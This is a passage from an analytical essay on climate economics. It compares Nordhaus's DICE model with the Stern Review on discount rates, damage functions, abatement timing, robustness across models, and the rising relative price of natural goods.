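The high return on other investments is also Nordhaus's reason for putting off most of the abatement. He argues that as societies grow richer, it becomes efficient to move more of their investment into cutting emissions.

Suppose a government could spend a dollar on cutting emissions today. If it instead invests the dollar at 5% a year, it will have about $11.50 in 50 years, enough to pay for eleven and a half times as much abatement at the same cost per tonne. In DICE-2023, the cost of replacing all fossil fuels also falls by 1% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that, whether or not anyone builds clean power stations in the meantime. This raises the multiple to nearly 16. At Stern's 1.4%, the dollar only doubles, and with the same fall in costs it pays for less than three times as much abatement.

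Preventing a tonne of emissions today does more good than preventing one in 50 years, because today's tonne would warm the planet for those 50 years. DICE includes that harm, so its optimal carbon price is above zero from the start. Nordhaus also accepts that the right timing depends on how irreversible the damage is. If later spending can't undo a loss, having a larger fund by then helps little.

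Outside the model, nobody has to set the money aside for the people whom warming will harm. This problem cannot arise in DICE because the planner who decides to cut emissions slowly also controls the world's saving.

A policy usually passes a cost-benefit test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do. DICE makes the difference between possible and actual compensation hard to see because it has only one average consumer in each period. If the return on the invested dollar goes to shareholders in Texas and the flood hits a rice farmer in Bangladesh, the model adds the gain and the loss together.

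Nordhaus can partly reply that future people inherit roads, companies and knowledge without any special fund, and that a climate policy that takes money out of investment leaves them with less of all these. This seems right about future people on average, but it gives no assurance to those who suffer most, who may own very little of what the world has saved. The investment argument would be considerably stronger if governments that relied on it created such a fund. Without one, the argument shows that waiting could leave everyone better off, but not that it will.

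### Nordhaus's three runs

To find out how much of the Stern Review's result came from discounting, Nordhaus updated DICE to 2005 data and ran it three times. The first run used his own parameters. The second changed only δ, to Stern's 0.1%. The third kept δ at 0.1% but raised η to 2.25 so that the model again matched observed returns and saving.

| Run | δ | η | Optimal price per tonne of carbon | Per tonne of CO2 |
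|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nordhaus's parameters | 3%, falling slowly to 1% | 1 | $17.12 in 2005, $84 in 2050, $270 in 2100 | $4.70, $23, $74 |
| 2. Stern's δ | 0.1% | 1 | $159 in 2005 | $43 |
| 3. Near-zero δ with recalibrated η | 0.1% | 2.25 | $19.55 in 2005 | $5.30 |

In run 1 the planner prevents 6% of emissions in 2005, 14% in 2050 and 25% in 2100, and the world warms by about 1.8 °C between 2000 and 2100. In run 2 the emissions cut reaches 50% by 2015. Changing δ alone multiplies the starting carbon price by nine, and Nordhaus writes that the climate-policy ramp "flattens out".

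The price in Run 2 is still only about half of the Review's $85 per tonne of CO2, so Stern's δ accounts for roughly half of the dollar gap between the two men's prices. Nordhaus could not identify what explained the rest because Stern's team had used a different model, but he thought the Review's damage estimates were much higher than usual. He also warned that results become extremely sensitive to other assumptions when δ is close to zero.

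Run 3 shows that δ alone does not determine the carbon price. It uses the same δ as run 2, but its price is about an eighth as high. Its price is only 14% higher than in run 1, even though its δ is 2.9 percentage points below run 1's starting value. With growth of 2% a year and no population growth, the Ramsey equation gives a starting discount rate of about 5% in run 1, 2.1% in run 2 and 4.6% in run 3.

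The carbon price depends on r as a whole, so a near-zero δ alone does not remove the gradual path. This counts against critics who attribute the gradual path to a low regard for people born later. In run 3, someone alive in 2100 counts for about nine-tenths as much as someone alive in 2005. The planner still does little for people in 2100 at first, because growth of 2% would make them more than six times as rich as people in 2005. With η at 2.25, an extra dollar is worth only about a seventieth as much to them as to people in 2005.

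Nordhaus chose the η in run 3 to reproduce the market return, so the run cannot show that the market return is the right one to use. Someone who thinks on ethical grounds that r should be 2% has no reason to change her mind.

Runs 1 and 3 also produce nearly the same price because both use an optimistic forecast in which people keep getting richer. If growth stopped, the discount rate at the start of run 1 would fall from 5% to 3%, while in run 3 it would fall from 4.6% to 0.1%. A planner using run 3's parameters would then want to protect the future climate far more urgently, and the two prices would diverge sharply.

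Both parameters also matter in other economists' estimates. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* reports a regression in which one extra percentage point of pure time preference lowers the social cost of carbon by $112 per tonne of carbon, or about $31 per tonne of CO2. Raising η by 1 lowers it by $45 per tonne of carbon, or about $12 per tonne of CO2.

### From waiting to a $50 carbon price

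Nordhaus recommended delay well before he built DICE. *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (Nordhaus 1975) modelled the world's energy supply over six 25-year periods. He thought too little was known to put a value on climate damage, so he set ceilings on atmospheric CO2 and looked for the most efficient way to stay below them. He called this method unsatisfactory. He also ruled out doing nothing, because without controls CO2 would double by about 2030.

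The efficient programme, however, required no change in the periods centred on 1970 and 1995, and cuts began only in the period centred on 2020. With a ceiling at double the natural level of CO2, the implied price in 1970 dollars was 5 cents per tonne of carbon in 1970 (about 1 cent per tonne of CO2) and $8.24 in 2020 (about $2.25 per tonne of CO2). The whole programme would cost about 0.05% of the present value of world output. Nordhaus concluded that there was "a comfortable amount of time" for research and planning. He returned to the problem in the *American Economic Review* with *Economic growth and climate* (1977).

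Under the ceiling in that early advice, CO2 did no harm until the ceiling was close, so there was little reason to pay for early cuts. In DICE, Nordhaus added a damage function, so every tonne did some harm and waiting was no longer optimal. Nordhaus (1992), in *An Optimal Transition Path for Controlling Greenhouse Gases*, compared five policies and found that a modest carbon tax would be efficient, while rigid limits on emissions or on the climate would impose significant net costs.

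ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, wrote in 2018 that the starting rate in this early work was just $5 a ton. If that means a ton of carbon, the unit Nordhaus used in both 1975 and 2006, it is about $1.40 per tonne of CO2. Dietz and Stern write in *Endogenous Growth, Convexity of Damage and Climate Risk* that many readers of the DICE papers concluded that the best policy consists of "modest and modestly increasing controls". They altered the model themselves and got deep emissions cuts.

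The main versions since then compare as follows. The discount rates are calculated for growth of 2% a year, except in the 2023 version, and the prices are in dollars of different years.

| Version | How the near-term discount rate arises | First optimal price per tonne of CO2 | Warming by 2100 on the optimal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | δ 3% + (η 1 × 2%) = 5% | about $1.40 | – |
| 2006 | δ 3% + (η 1 × 2%) = 5% | $4.70 in 2005 | 1.8 °C above 2000 |
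| 2007 | δ 1.5% + (η 2 × 2%) = 5.5% | $7.40 in 2005 | 2.6 °C |
| 2017 | δ 1.5% + (η 1.45 × 2%) = 4.4% | $31 in 2015 | 3.5 °C |
| 2023 | 2% risk-free + 2.5% for risk = 4.5% | $50 in 2020 | 2.6 °C |

Between 2006 and 2007 Nordhaus halved δ, which critics had attacked most, and doubled η. As in run 3, the discount rate hardly changed. Over the whole period it stayed between about 4.4% and 5.5%, while the starting price rose more than tenfold after 2006. The high rate helps to explain why every version started below Stern's price, but not most of the increase in the starting price.

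If the price in run 1 had climbed on schedule, it would have reached only about $8 by 2020, so most of the rise to $50 must come from changes in the model itself, and a small part from inflation. ITIF instead attributes the increase to delay, arguing that governments rejected a low early price, emissions accumulated, and controlling them became more expensive.

Nordhaus (2018) examined these changes in *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming* because standard statistical tests cannot be applied to a model like DICE. He found that the largest revisions were in the economics, including world output and damages, with much smaller changes to the climate science.

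The damage estimate changed again in 2023, when Barrage and Nordhaus used published studies to raise the estimated loss from 3 °C of warming from 1.2% of output to 1.6%. They added 1% for tipping points, at which part of the climate system changes abruptly, and 0.5% for harms that the studies omit, such as the loss of species. The last figure is a judgement. Together these changes nearly doubled the damage coefficient. The new version of the model also let the planner cut greenhouse gases other than industrial CO2, and used a carbon cycle in which oceans and plants absorb a shrinking share of emissions. On the optimal path, warming by 2100 fell from 3.5 °C to 2.6 °C.

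Barrage and Nordhaus also changed how they arrived at the discount rate. They began with a risk-free return of 2% and added half of a 5% risk premium, on the assumption that the benefits of cutting emissions rise and fall with the economy about half as much as the returns on ordinary investments do. More than half of the 4.5% rate therefore comes from an assumption about risk, and less than half from δ and ηg. If the benefits of cutting emissions had no connection with the state of the economy, the near-term rate would be 2%. Barrage and Nordhaus concede that the evidence for the assumption is thin. (A further adjustment, for uncertainty about growth, makes the rate decline over time, so the 2020 price is almost the same as at a constant 4%.)

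Nordhaus's public warnings grew stronger as the numbers changed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why a climate economist is giving carbon's 'social cost' a second look* said he had been "the voice of climate-change incrementalism" for decades, but reported that in December 2016 he gave his starkest warning yet about the slow pace of climate policy. He wrote that the 2 °C target would be extremely difficult to reach even if governments soon adopted ambitious policies.

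The versions also differ on how costly it is to act too fast. In the 2007 calibration, according to Econlib, setting the carbon tax too high could be worse than having no tax. In DICE-2023, the gain over current policies, in present value, is about $120 trillion for the optimal path and $107 trillion for a path that holds warming to 2 °C. Both figures assume that every country takes part and uses the same carbon price. On those assumptions, choosing the 2 °C path over the optimal one costs about a tenth as much as continuing with current policies, under which the world's average carbon price is about $6 a tonne. Holding warming to 1.5 °C is infeasible in the model.

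## What else decides whether the model says wait

Using Stern's δ multiplies Nordhaus's carbon price by nine, and the other differences together double the result, which gives the Review's price. Nordhaus therefore had good grounds for calling the discount rate the main difference between him and Stern. But δ accounts for only about half of the dollar gap between the two prices, and the assumptions behind the doubling drew far less attention.

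Nordhaus was suspicious of the Review's damage estimates, which combined rapid, unending growth with a more sensitive climate, catastrophic risks, health effects and an adjustment for inequality between countries. He also objected that Stern's team had used his and Joseph Boyer's projections for the years after 2100, which the two had called particularly unreliable. Economists who changed one part of DICE and left the rest alone provide clearer evidence of how such assumptions affect the results.

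### How much harm warming does

The version of DICE that Nordhaus and Boyer published in 2000 treated climate change as a serious problem, yet its optimal policy lowered the projected temperature in 2195 by only 0.2 °C. In *The Economics of Inaction on Climate Change*, Ackerman and Finlayson (2006) made three changes to the model to find out why.

One was to set δ to zero. Another concerned the damage function, which in that version was

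D = −0.0045T + 0.0035T²

where D is the damage and T is the warming since 1900 in degrees. The negative term makes D negative until T reaches about 1.3, so the first degree of warming does the world good. Nordhaus and Boyer had inferred from American data that people enjoy outdoor recreation most where the yearly average temperature is about 20 °C, roughly that of Houston. The world average is about 14.5 °C. In their model the world gained from warming until 2045, and those were the decades that counted most after discounting. Ackerman and Finlayson deleted the negative term. They also adopted two corrections to the climate equations from the economist William Cline, who thought that DICE overstated both the cooling effect of sulphate pollution and the speed at which CO2 leaves the air.

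The optimal carbon prices for 2195, in 1995 dollars per tonne of CO2, came out as follows.

| Change to the model | δ starting at 3% | δ of zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | $38 | $122 |
| Climate corrections | $40 | $136 |
| No benefit from mild warming | $43 | $144 |
| Both | $45 | $158 |

The discount rate matters most here, but it also affects how much the other two changes matter. Together they add $7 when δ is high and $36 when it is zero. A planner who discounts heavily has little reason to care about the shape of the damage curve a century from now.

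For 1995, by contrast, the prices with δ left at 3% range from $1.60 to about $4.40, so modest corrections to the science and the damage function could nearly triple the starting price without any change in discounting. All three changes together raised it to $54. Ackerman and Finlayson thought the discount rate was probably the most important of their three factors, but added that this might only reflect how little they had altered the damage function, since they had left its treatment of catastrophe alone.

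Dietz and Stern altered it far more. They kept δ at 1.5%, although Stern thought this much too high, and η at 1.5. Together these give a discount rate of 4.5% when consumption grows by 2% a year. But Dietz and Stern changed three other things.

In standard DICE, a hot year destroys part of that year's output and does little to later years. Dietz and Stern let some of the damage fall on productivity instead, so the economy stayed poorer afterwards. They also made damage rise more steeply at high temperatures. On the standard curve, 4 °C of warming destroys only 4% of output, and it takes about 18 °C to destroy half. In one version, they followed Weitzman and assumed that half would be lost at 6 °C, and in a harsher version, at 4 °C. They also tried a higher climate sensitivity, which is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of CO2. The usual value is 3 °C, and the UN's climate panel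 put the chance that it exceeds 6 °C at no more than 10%.

| Assumptions | Emissions cut in 2015 | Carbon price in 2015, per tonne of CO2 | Emissions cut in 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DICE | 16% | $12 | 27% |
| Damage to productivity | 27% | $32 | 61% |
| The same, with half of output lost at 6 °C | 29% | $36 | 67% |
| The same, with half of output lost at 4 °C | 40% | $63 | 89% |
| Half lost at 6 °C and a climate sensitivity of 6 °C | 43% | $74 | 100% |

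Damage to productivity alone multiplies the price by 2.7. When the lasting damage falls on capital such as roads and buildings, the price rises less, to about $21. Together, the changes in the bottom row multiply the price by six, not far short of the ninefold increase that Nordhaus got from Stern's δ. A high discount rate is therefore compatible with deep early cuts if warming does enough harm.

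Dietz and Stern acknowledge that nobody has evidence on the total economic effect of warming above 3 °C, so the loss they use for 4 °C, half of output, is an assumption. They argue that a loss of only 4%, at temperatures the Earth has probably not seen for ten million years, is an assumption too. They also warn that DICE leaves out the cost of changing the economy quickly, which could make their steepest early emissions cuts infeasible.

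In their results, the assumed damage also affects the discount rate. In standard DICE, average consumption in 2205 is more than 15 times what it was in 2005. If half of output is lost at 4 °C and nobody controls emissions, average consumption peaks before 2100 and ends up near or below its starting level. With zero growth, the Ramsey equation gives a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 4.5%. According to Ackerman and Finlayson, Dasgupta suggested in 2001 that Nordhaus's rate was high partly because he expected limited damage and therefore continued growth.

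Tol's analysis of published estimates allows a rough comparison of the effects of δ and climate damage. One extra percentage point of δ lowers the median social cost of carbon by about $18 per tonne of CO2, while extra damage of 1% of GDP at 2.5 °C of warming raises it by about $5.50. Offsetting one point of δ would therefore take extra damage of more than 3% of GDP, which would more than double the damage estimate in DICE-2023. These figures are averages over many unlike models, but they support the usual view that the discount rate matters more than any ordinary disagreement about damage.

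### How soon the warming comes

The higher the discount rate, the more the timing of damage matters. If the harm from a tonne of CO2 arrives 10 years after the emission instead of 40, its present value rises by a factor of 4.3 at a discount rate of 5%, but only by half at 1.4%. An error in the climate equations that makes the modelled planet warm too slowly therefore affects Nordhaus's argument much more than Stern's.

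In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (2020), Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues updated the carbon cycle, temperature equations and damage function of the DICE version whose optimal path had reached 3.5 °C by 2100. They then ran the model with the values of δ and η that experts had recommended. The optimal path met the 2 °C target for about three-quarters of the experts and the 1.5 °C target for about a third. Because every run used the same updated model, the differences between experts came entirely from δ and η.

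Another argument for waiting is that temperature takes time to respond to emissions. If the lag is long, a government that wants to stay below 2 °C can allow more emissions at first and cut them later, before the warming arrives. Derek Lemoine and Ivan Rudik calculated in *Steering the Climate System* (2017) that using this lag would make a temperature limit considerably cheaper to meet. Linus Mattauch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the lag came from a misreading of climate science. The oceans do warm slowly, but they also absorb CO2, and the two effects roughly cancel, so most of the warming from a tonne of CO2 follows soon after it is emitted. With the lag corrected, the cheapest path to 2 °C started with a high carbon price.

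The warming also lasts a long time. The Stanford economist Lawrence Goulder (2020) notes that even if people stopped emitting CO2, its concentration would take one to three centuries to return to the pre-industrial level. Some losses, such as the extinction of species, would be permanent. He calculated that at the 2018 rate of emissions, the world had an even chance of reaching 1.5 °C of warming within 10 to 20 years and 2 °C within 28 to 48, depending on how strongly temperature responds to CO2. Full compliance with the 2015 Paris pledges would lengthen those periods by only about a tenth.

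### Whether cutting early makes later cuts cheaper

A Cato Institute critique of the Stern Review argued for modest controls at first and strict ones later, as damage increases. It questioned the Review's claim that immediate, aggressive regulation would speed up technical progress so much that further emissions reductions would cost almost nothing. If clean technology gets cheaper by itself, a government that waits can buy the same emissions cut for less. Goulder accepts that delay has this benefit. He could not put a number on it but assumed it would offset only part of the cost.

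In DICE, clean technology gets cheaper by itself, and the cost of cutting emissions in one period does not depend on earlier action. Michael Grubb, Claudia Wieners and Pu Yang criticize this assumption in *Modeling myths* (2021), arguing that power stations, cities and industries change slowly, that clean equipment gets cheaper as people gain experience making it, and that each investment affects which later ones are worthwhile.

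When faster change costs more, waiting can be more expensive than starting now, even at a high discount rate. In a made-up example, a country has to replace all its coal plants within 40 years, and the yearly cost rises with the square of the pace, because a rushed programme runs short of engineers and scraps plants that still work. If the country waits 20 years and then replaces 5% of the plants a year, it pays twice as much in total as it would by replacing 2.5% a year from the start. Discounting shrinks the penalty, since the country that waits also pays later. Waiting costs about 72% more in present value at a discount rate of 1.4%, and about 9% more at 5%. The cheapest schedule at 5% starts immediately but slowly, replacing less than 1% of the plants in the first year. These figures exclude the climate damage from running the coal plants longer.

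The carbon price can therefore be a poor guide to how much a country should do now. Adrien Vogt-Schilb, Guy Meunier and Stéphane Hallegatte found in *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense* (2018) that the best plan may begin with heavy spending even when the optimal carbon price starts low and rises for decades. A railway or a clean power station prevents emissions long after it is built, so its value depends partly on the higher carbon prices of later years. Starting with an expensive sector can also make sense if it will take longest to change. Nordhaus's low starting price alone doesn't support the conclusion that a government should invest little.

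Learning by doing also weakens the case for waiting. If costs fall because people build things, solar panels won't become cheap while everyone waits to buy them. Stern's team wrote in Prospect that renewable electricity is now cheaper than fossil-fuel electricity in much of the world. That is a better outcome than the Cato critique predicted, though it doesn't settle who was right about timing. A country that bought no panels until they were cheap benefited from waiting, but only because other countries had bought them when they were expensive.

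Research can follow past investment in the same way. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) modelled an economy in which scientists choose between improving clean and dirty technologies. Scientists earn more by working on whichever is already ahead, so without government intervention the dirty technologies keep improving and the eventual switch becomes slower and more costly. Acemoglu and colleagues ran the model with both Stern's δ of 0.1% and Nordhaus's later value of 1.5%. When clean energy could easily replace dirty energy, the best policy under both rates was to move research to clean technology immediately, using subsidies as well as a carbon tax. When substitution was harder, the rate mattered more.

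This is probably the clearest case in which the disputed parameter makes little difference to the first step. But it applies only to research, and a planner could fund a lot of research while leaving most coal plants running.

### Paying to avoid risk

The standard welfare function uses one number, η, for both how much people mind inequality between rich and poor generations and how much they mind risk. Oddly, raising η to represent a more cautious society therefore usually lowers the carbon price in a growing economy. In Tol's data, an increase of 1 in η reduces the median price by about $21 per tonne of CO2.

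*Declining CO2 price paths*, by Kent Daniel, Robert Litterman and Gernot Wagner (2019), separates the two attitudes with a welfare function that economists use to study financial markets. In its model, a society that dislikes risk pays a high carbon price at the start, when it knows least about how bad the damage will be. The price then falls as people learn more and clean technology improves. This reverses Nordhaus's ramp, and greater aversion to risk raises the starting price further.

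The risk premium in DICE-2023 lowers the price instead, because Barrage and Nordhaus assumed that emission cuts bring the largest benefits when the economy does well. That is plausible if rapid growth causes high emissions and leaves more output for climate change to damage. But if the worst futures are poor because of climate damage, the benefits come when people need them most, and a cautious society should accept a lower return on emission cuts, as it does on insurance. Which case matters more depends on whether uncertainty about growth or uncertainty about damage is larger, and economists have little evidence on the second.

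### One hundred models

With so many assumptions in dispute, a government could average the models or look for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches. It combines five scenarios of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, two versions of abatement costs and five damage functions to make 100 models. It calculates the best path of emission cuts for each model, then tests all 100 paths in all 100 models.

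They judged each path by its regret, the welfare lost by following it instead of the best path for the model that turns out to be true. Their preferred rule, minimax regret, picks the path whose largest regret is smallest. That path reached zero emissions in 2050, whereas about 80% of the candidates got there later, and 30% only after 2100. Warming on the chosen path peaked at 2.2 °C on average and never exceeded 2.6 °C. Across all combinations of path and model, the average peak was 2.6 °C and the highest was 5 °C.

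The path is so strict because emitting too much causes more regret than emitting too little. Exceeding the best level by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon, or some 44 years of emissions at the 2018 rate, caused about four times as much average regret as falling short by the same amount. The largest regret was about fifteen times as great. The worst cases came mostly from a damage function in which heat permanently slows economic growth, the same kind of assumption that had a large effect in Dietz and Stern's version of DICE.

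Rennels and her co-authors used a δ of 0.5% and an η of 1 for their main results, and a δ of 1% and an η of 1.5 as a check. With growth of 2%, these give discount rates of 2.5% and 4%. The higher rate generally made the individual paths less strict, but the chosen path was still stringent and the regret was still lopsided. They did not test Stern's δ of 0.1%, which would presumably have strengthened the result, or a rate as high as Nordhaus's original 5%. They expect a high enough rate would reduce the imbalance.

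The 2050 date deserves some caution because minimax regret ignores probabilities, so a single extreme damage function can determine the answer even if few economists believe it. Rennels and colleagues respond that a milder rule, which selects the path with the lowest average regret, also reaches zero in 2050. Yet when they gave every model equal weight and designed a path to maximize average welfare, it reached zero nearly thirty years later. These results are hard to reconcile, because the path with the lowest average regret is necessarily also the one with the highest average welfare. The likely explanation is that the milder rule was applied only to the 100 ready-made paths, while the later path was designed freely. If so, some of the difference comes from the limited set of options rather than from aversion to regret.

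The study also fixes each path at the start, so its planner never learns or changes course. This leaves out a common reason for waiting, that better information may arrive. The prospect of learning can favour either waiting or acting early, because both kinds of mistake are hard to reverse. A government that builds too many wind farms is stuck with them for a few decades, while excess CO2 lasts for centuries.

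### Stern's damage forecasts after twenty years

Since so much depends on damage, it matters whether the Review's forecasts have held up. The easiest to check is the one about extreme weather. Roger Pielke, an American political scientist who studies disaster losses, compared that forecast with the record in October 2026, nearly twenty years after the Review was published.

The forecast began with a paper by Robert Muir-Wood and colleagues, which Pielke had commissioned for a workshop in May 2006. The Review cited it as evidence that weather losses had risen by 2% a year since the 1970s, after adjusting for inflation and for growth in wealth and population. According to Pielke, the paper found a rise of 1% a year for 1970 to 2005 and no significant trend for 1950 to 2005. The shorter period was also misleading because it began with a decade of few American hurricanes and ended with Hurricane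 Katrina. Stern's team extended the 2% trend into the future, also tried faster growth for later decades, and said the results were probably underestimates.

Based on figures from the reinsurer Munich Re, the Review's own source, this projection implied losses of 0.41% of GDP in 2025, but recorded losses were 0.18%. From 2006 to 2025, losses exceeded the projection only in 2017, and they totaled $4.3 trillion instead of the projected $7.0 trillion. Figures from the insurance broker Aon give a smaller shortfall of $1.5 trillion.

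Pielke is not a neutral judge, as he published his criticism of the Review in 2007 and has defended it since. But two separate sets of figures support him on this forecast, and he seems to be right. He quotes and rejects the Guardian's verdict from that same week, which was that Stern's analysis had proved sound and had, if anything, underestimated the speed of warming and its economic consequences.

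Stern's team argued in Prospect that the greatest dangers had moved closer, because tipping points that scientists once expected at 3.5 or 4 °C of warming might come at 2 to 2.5 °C. They did not discuss losses from storms and floods, which may have been lower than Stern expected even as the risk of losing the Amazon forest grew. The Review's headline range of 5% to 20% rested mainly on losses after 2100, so twenty years of insurance data can neither confirm nor refute it. For the same reason, Stern's team can hardly say that events have confirmed those figures, especially as they now think a percentage of GDP is the wrong way to express such a loss.

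Correcting the error about extreme weather would not change the recommended carbon price much. On Tol's figures, reducing the estimated damage at 2.5 °C of warming by 0.5% of GDP lowers the median estimate by less than $3 per tonne of CO2. It lowers the estimate by about $17 at the top of the published range, where low discount rates give the distant future more weight.

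## Harms that are slow and hard to price

Insurers add up storm losses every year, but nobody keeps such accounts for an extinct species, a homeland lost to the sea or a people's fading influence over its own government. Economists may leave these harms out of a cost-benefit test, price them as if extra goods would make up for them, or use a central forecast that excludes the worst outcomes. Discounting then reduces the present value of any future harms that are still counted.

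### Harms that economists leave out

Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, found that climate models covered non-market harms patchily at best. In the original DICE model, the non-market effects of 2.5 °C of warming were a small net benefit. In Richard Tol's FUND model, the largest cost of warming worldwide was extra air conditioning in developing countries, mostly in Africa. Stern's team allowed for a non-market loss of 0.7% of world GDP at 2.5 °C, but had no figure for social effects such as migration and armed conflict.

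For the 2016 version of DICE, Nordhaus took published damage estimates and added 25% to cover non-market harm. *Relative Prices and Climate Policy* (Drupp and Hänsel, 2021) compares this addition with expert estimates. In the early 1990s, Nordhaus surveyed 19 experts and was surprised that they attributed only a little over a third of the damage to non-market goods. In a later survey, 213 experts put the share at about half. If they are right, the addition should be 100%, which would raise estimated total damage by 60%.

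In Drupp and Hänsel's version of DICE, raising non-market damage at 3 °C from zero to 9.5% of GDP increases the 2020 social cost of carbon from $49 to $263 per tonne of CO2. Lowering the rate of pure time preference, δ, from 6% to zero increases it from $11 to $245. Both input ranges cover roughly 95% of expert opinion, so in dollar terms, disagreement about the size of these harms changes the social cost of carbon almost as much as disagreement about pure time preference.

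Officials can also stop pricing a harm that economists have priced for decades. Fine particles and ozone cause heart and lung disease, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to put a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its air-pollution rules would prevent. In January 2026, it stopped doing so in its economic analysis of a rule on new gas turbines. The EPA still counts what such rules cost companies and estimates how many tonnes of pollution they prevent.

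The EPA justified this by saying that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision, and that it would not return to dollar values until it had more confidence in the modelling. It denied that this meant ignoring people's health. Critics answered that a benefit without a dollar figure will in practice count as zero next to a cost that has one. Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems*, had already described the same problem with nature, where people often assume that something without a price has no value.

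The critics have the better argument. In 2024 the EPA estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles would bring up to $46 billion of health benefits in 2032, at a cost of about $590 million. If the true benefit were only a tenth of that, it would still be nearly eight times the cost. Uncertainty that large is a reason to publish a wide range rather than no estimate. The discount rate matters little here because most of the people who would benefit are already alive.

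### When goods multiply and nature does not

Economists who put a dollar value on a lost wetland must also decide what it will be worth in a hundred years. Sterner and Persson argued that the price of a wetland relative to other goods should rise if people have ever more of those goods but no additional wetlands.

They compared this with the market for servants. A century or two ago, perhaps 5% of people employed servants. Average incomes have since grown enormously, but the share of people with servants has not, because servants' wages rose at least as fast. Food shows what happens when the supply shrinks. Agriculture accounts for about 24% of world output, so losing 1% of the harvest might cost 0.24% of GDP. Losing half of it would cost far more than 12%, because people would bid up the price of the remaining food.

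The formula for the price rise comes from a welfare function with two goods, where C is the consumption of ordinary goods and E is the amount of a natural good:

U = [αC^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α sets how much weight ordinary goods have in welfare. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one good replaces the other. If the relative price of the natural good rises by 1%, people use about σ% less of it relative to ordinary goods. The price of the natural good is the amount of C that would make up for losing one unit of E, which works out as

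p = ((1 − α)/α) × (C/E)^(1/σ)

If C grows at a rate g_C and E at g_E, then C/E grows at roughly g_C − g_E, and the price rises each year by

(g_C − g_E)/σ

If ordinary goods grow by 2% a year, the natural good does not grow, and σ is 0.5, the price rises by 4% a year. An economist who discounts at 5% but lets the price rise by 4% in effect discounts the loss of nature at about 1%. The table applies the same growth rates and 5% discount rate to natural damage that occurs in 100 years and would cost $1 million at today's prices.

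| σ | Yearly rise in relative price | Effective discount rate | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (goods replace nature perfectly) | 0% | 5% | $7,600 |
| 1.7 | 1.2% | 3.8% | $24,000 |
| 1 | 2% | 3% | $52,000 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 1% | $370,000 |

If the natural good also shrinks by 1% a year and σ is 0.5, the effective rate falls to minus 1%, and the present value rises to about $2.7 million.

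This weakens Nordhaus's case for investing first and cutting emissions later. A dollar invested at 5% a year grows to $131 in a century. But if the price of nature rises by 4% a year, it will be about fifty times as high by then, so the $131 will buy only 2.6 times as much nature as a dollar would buy today, and none of what has disappeared for good.

Sterner and Persson tested the argument in DICE. They assumed people get 10% of their welfare from environmental goods and set σ at 0.5. They also followed the Stern Review in making non-market losses as large as market ones, so total damage at 2.5 °C came to 2.1% of GDP. With Nordhaus's δ and no change in relative prices, CO2 in the air passed 600 parts per million by 2100, and the world eventually warmed by more than 3.5 °C. With Stern's δ, CO2 levelled off just under 450 parts per million and warming stayed close to 2 °C. When they used Nordhaus's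 δ but let the price of nature rise, the climate was nearly the same as with Stern's δ. Emission cuts started more slowly than with Stern's δ but later became deeper.

The result depends heavily on σ. When Sterner and Persson raised it from 0.5 to 1, relative prices made almost no difference to emissions.

The likely reason, which Drupp and Hänsel found, is that the price of lost nature in DICE already rises with income, roughly as it would if σ were 1. DICE counts damage from warming as a percentage of output, so the same warming costs twice as many dollars once the economy has doubled. Sterner and Persson had thought that DICE assumed perfect replacement, because Nordhaus adds non-market losses to market ones and subtracts the total from output. On the figures in the table, lowering σ from 1 to 0.5 adds two percentage points a year to the price rise, not the four it would add starting from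 perfect replacement.

### How easily goods replace nature

When Drupp and Hänsel put Sterner and Persson's assumptions about rising relative prices into the 2016 version of DICE, optimal warming peaked at about 2.6 °C instead of 3.4 °C. Stern's δ lowered the peak slightly more, to 2.5 °C.

Their preferred settings have a smaller effect. With σ at about 0.9, the relative price of non-market goods rises by 4.1% a year in 2020, when consumption in DICE is growing fast, and by 1.9% a year in 2100. The social cost of carbon is more than 50% higher than it would be if ordinary goods were perfect substitutes for non-market goods, and optimal warming peaks at 3.1 °C instead of 3.7 °C. Lowering δ by 0.6 percentage points would have the same effect on peak warming. The increase over standard DICE is smaller because standard DICE already includes part of the effect.

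The σ of 0.9 is a compromise between two conflicting kinds of evidence. Economists who build these models have mostly assumed that nature is hard to replace, with an average σ of about 0.7. Drupp and Hänsel also collected 40 studies of what people would pay for non-market goods, which imply an average of about 1.3. Estimates from individual studies range from 0.3 to 10, but even raising σ from 0.7 to 1.3 lowers the 2020 social cost of carbon from $117 to $70 per tonne of CO2.

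A larger collection of studies suggests that ecosystem services are easier to replace. *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2023) uses 735 estimates from 396 surveys that asked people what they would pay for ecosystem services, such as clean water or a forest to walk in. On average, people with 10% more income would pay about 6% more. In the welfare function above, this income elasticity of 0.6 equals 1/σ, so σ is about 1.7. Because many ecosystems are also shrinking, the relative price of their services still rises by about 1.7% a year.

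But these surveys ask about limited changes, usually while most of the natural good still exists. Someone may accept a less pleasant park in exchange for a better-paid job, but no amount of money would replace the last clean water. Sterner and Persson point out that σ becomes very small as people approach the minimum they need. They add that the average σ across many goods can mislead, because the goods that are hardest to replace take up a growing share of total value. The surveys are probably a fair guide to moderate losses, but they are weak evidence about losing most of an ecosystem.

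In 2024, Drupp, Hänsel and their co-authors proposed that governments set the income elasticity at 1, so that the value of an ecosystem service rises in proportion to income. They chose 1 as a middle position between survey estimates of 0.4 to 0.8 and values of up to 2 that some experts have used. Governments often make the same adjustment for health and travel time saved, but rarely for nature. The Netherlands is an exception, raising the value of nature by a standard 1% a year.

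Under the proposed rule, income growth of 2% cancels out a discount rate of 2%, so a forest's services in 2120 count for as much as its services today. Over a century, this adds 131% to the present value of an ecosystem that stays the same size, and more than 180% if the ecosystem shrinks as fast as the world's threatened species have been declining.

### Catastrophe and the fat tail

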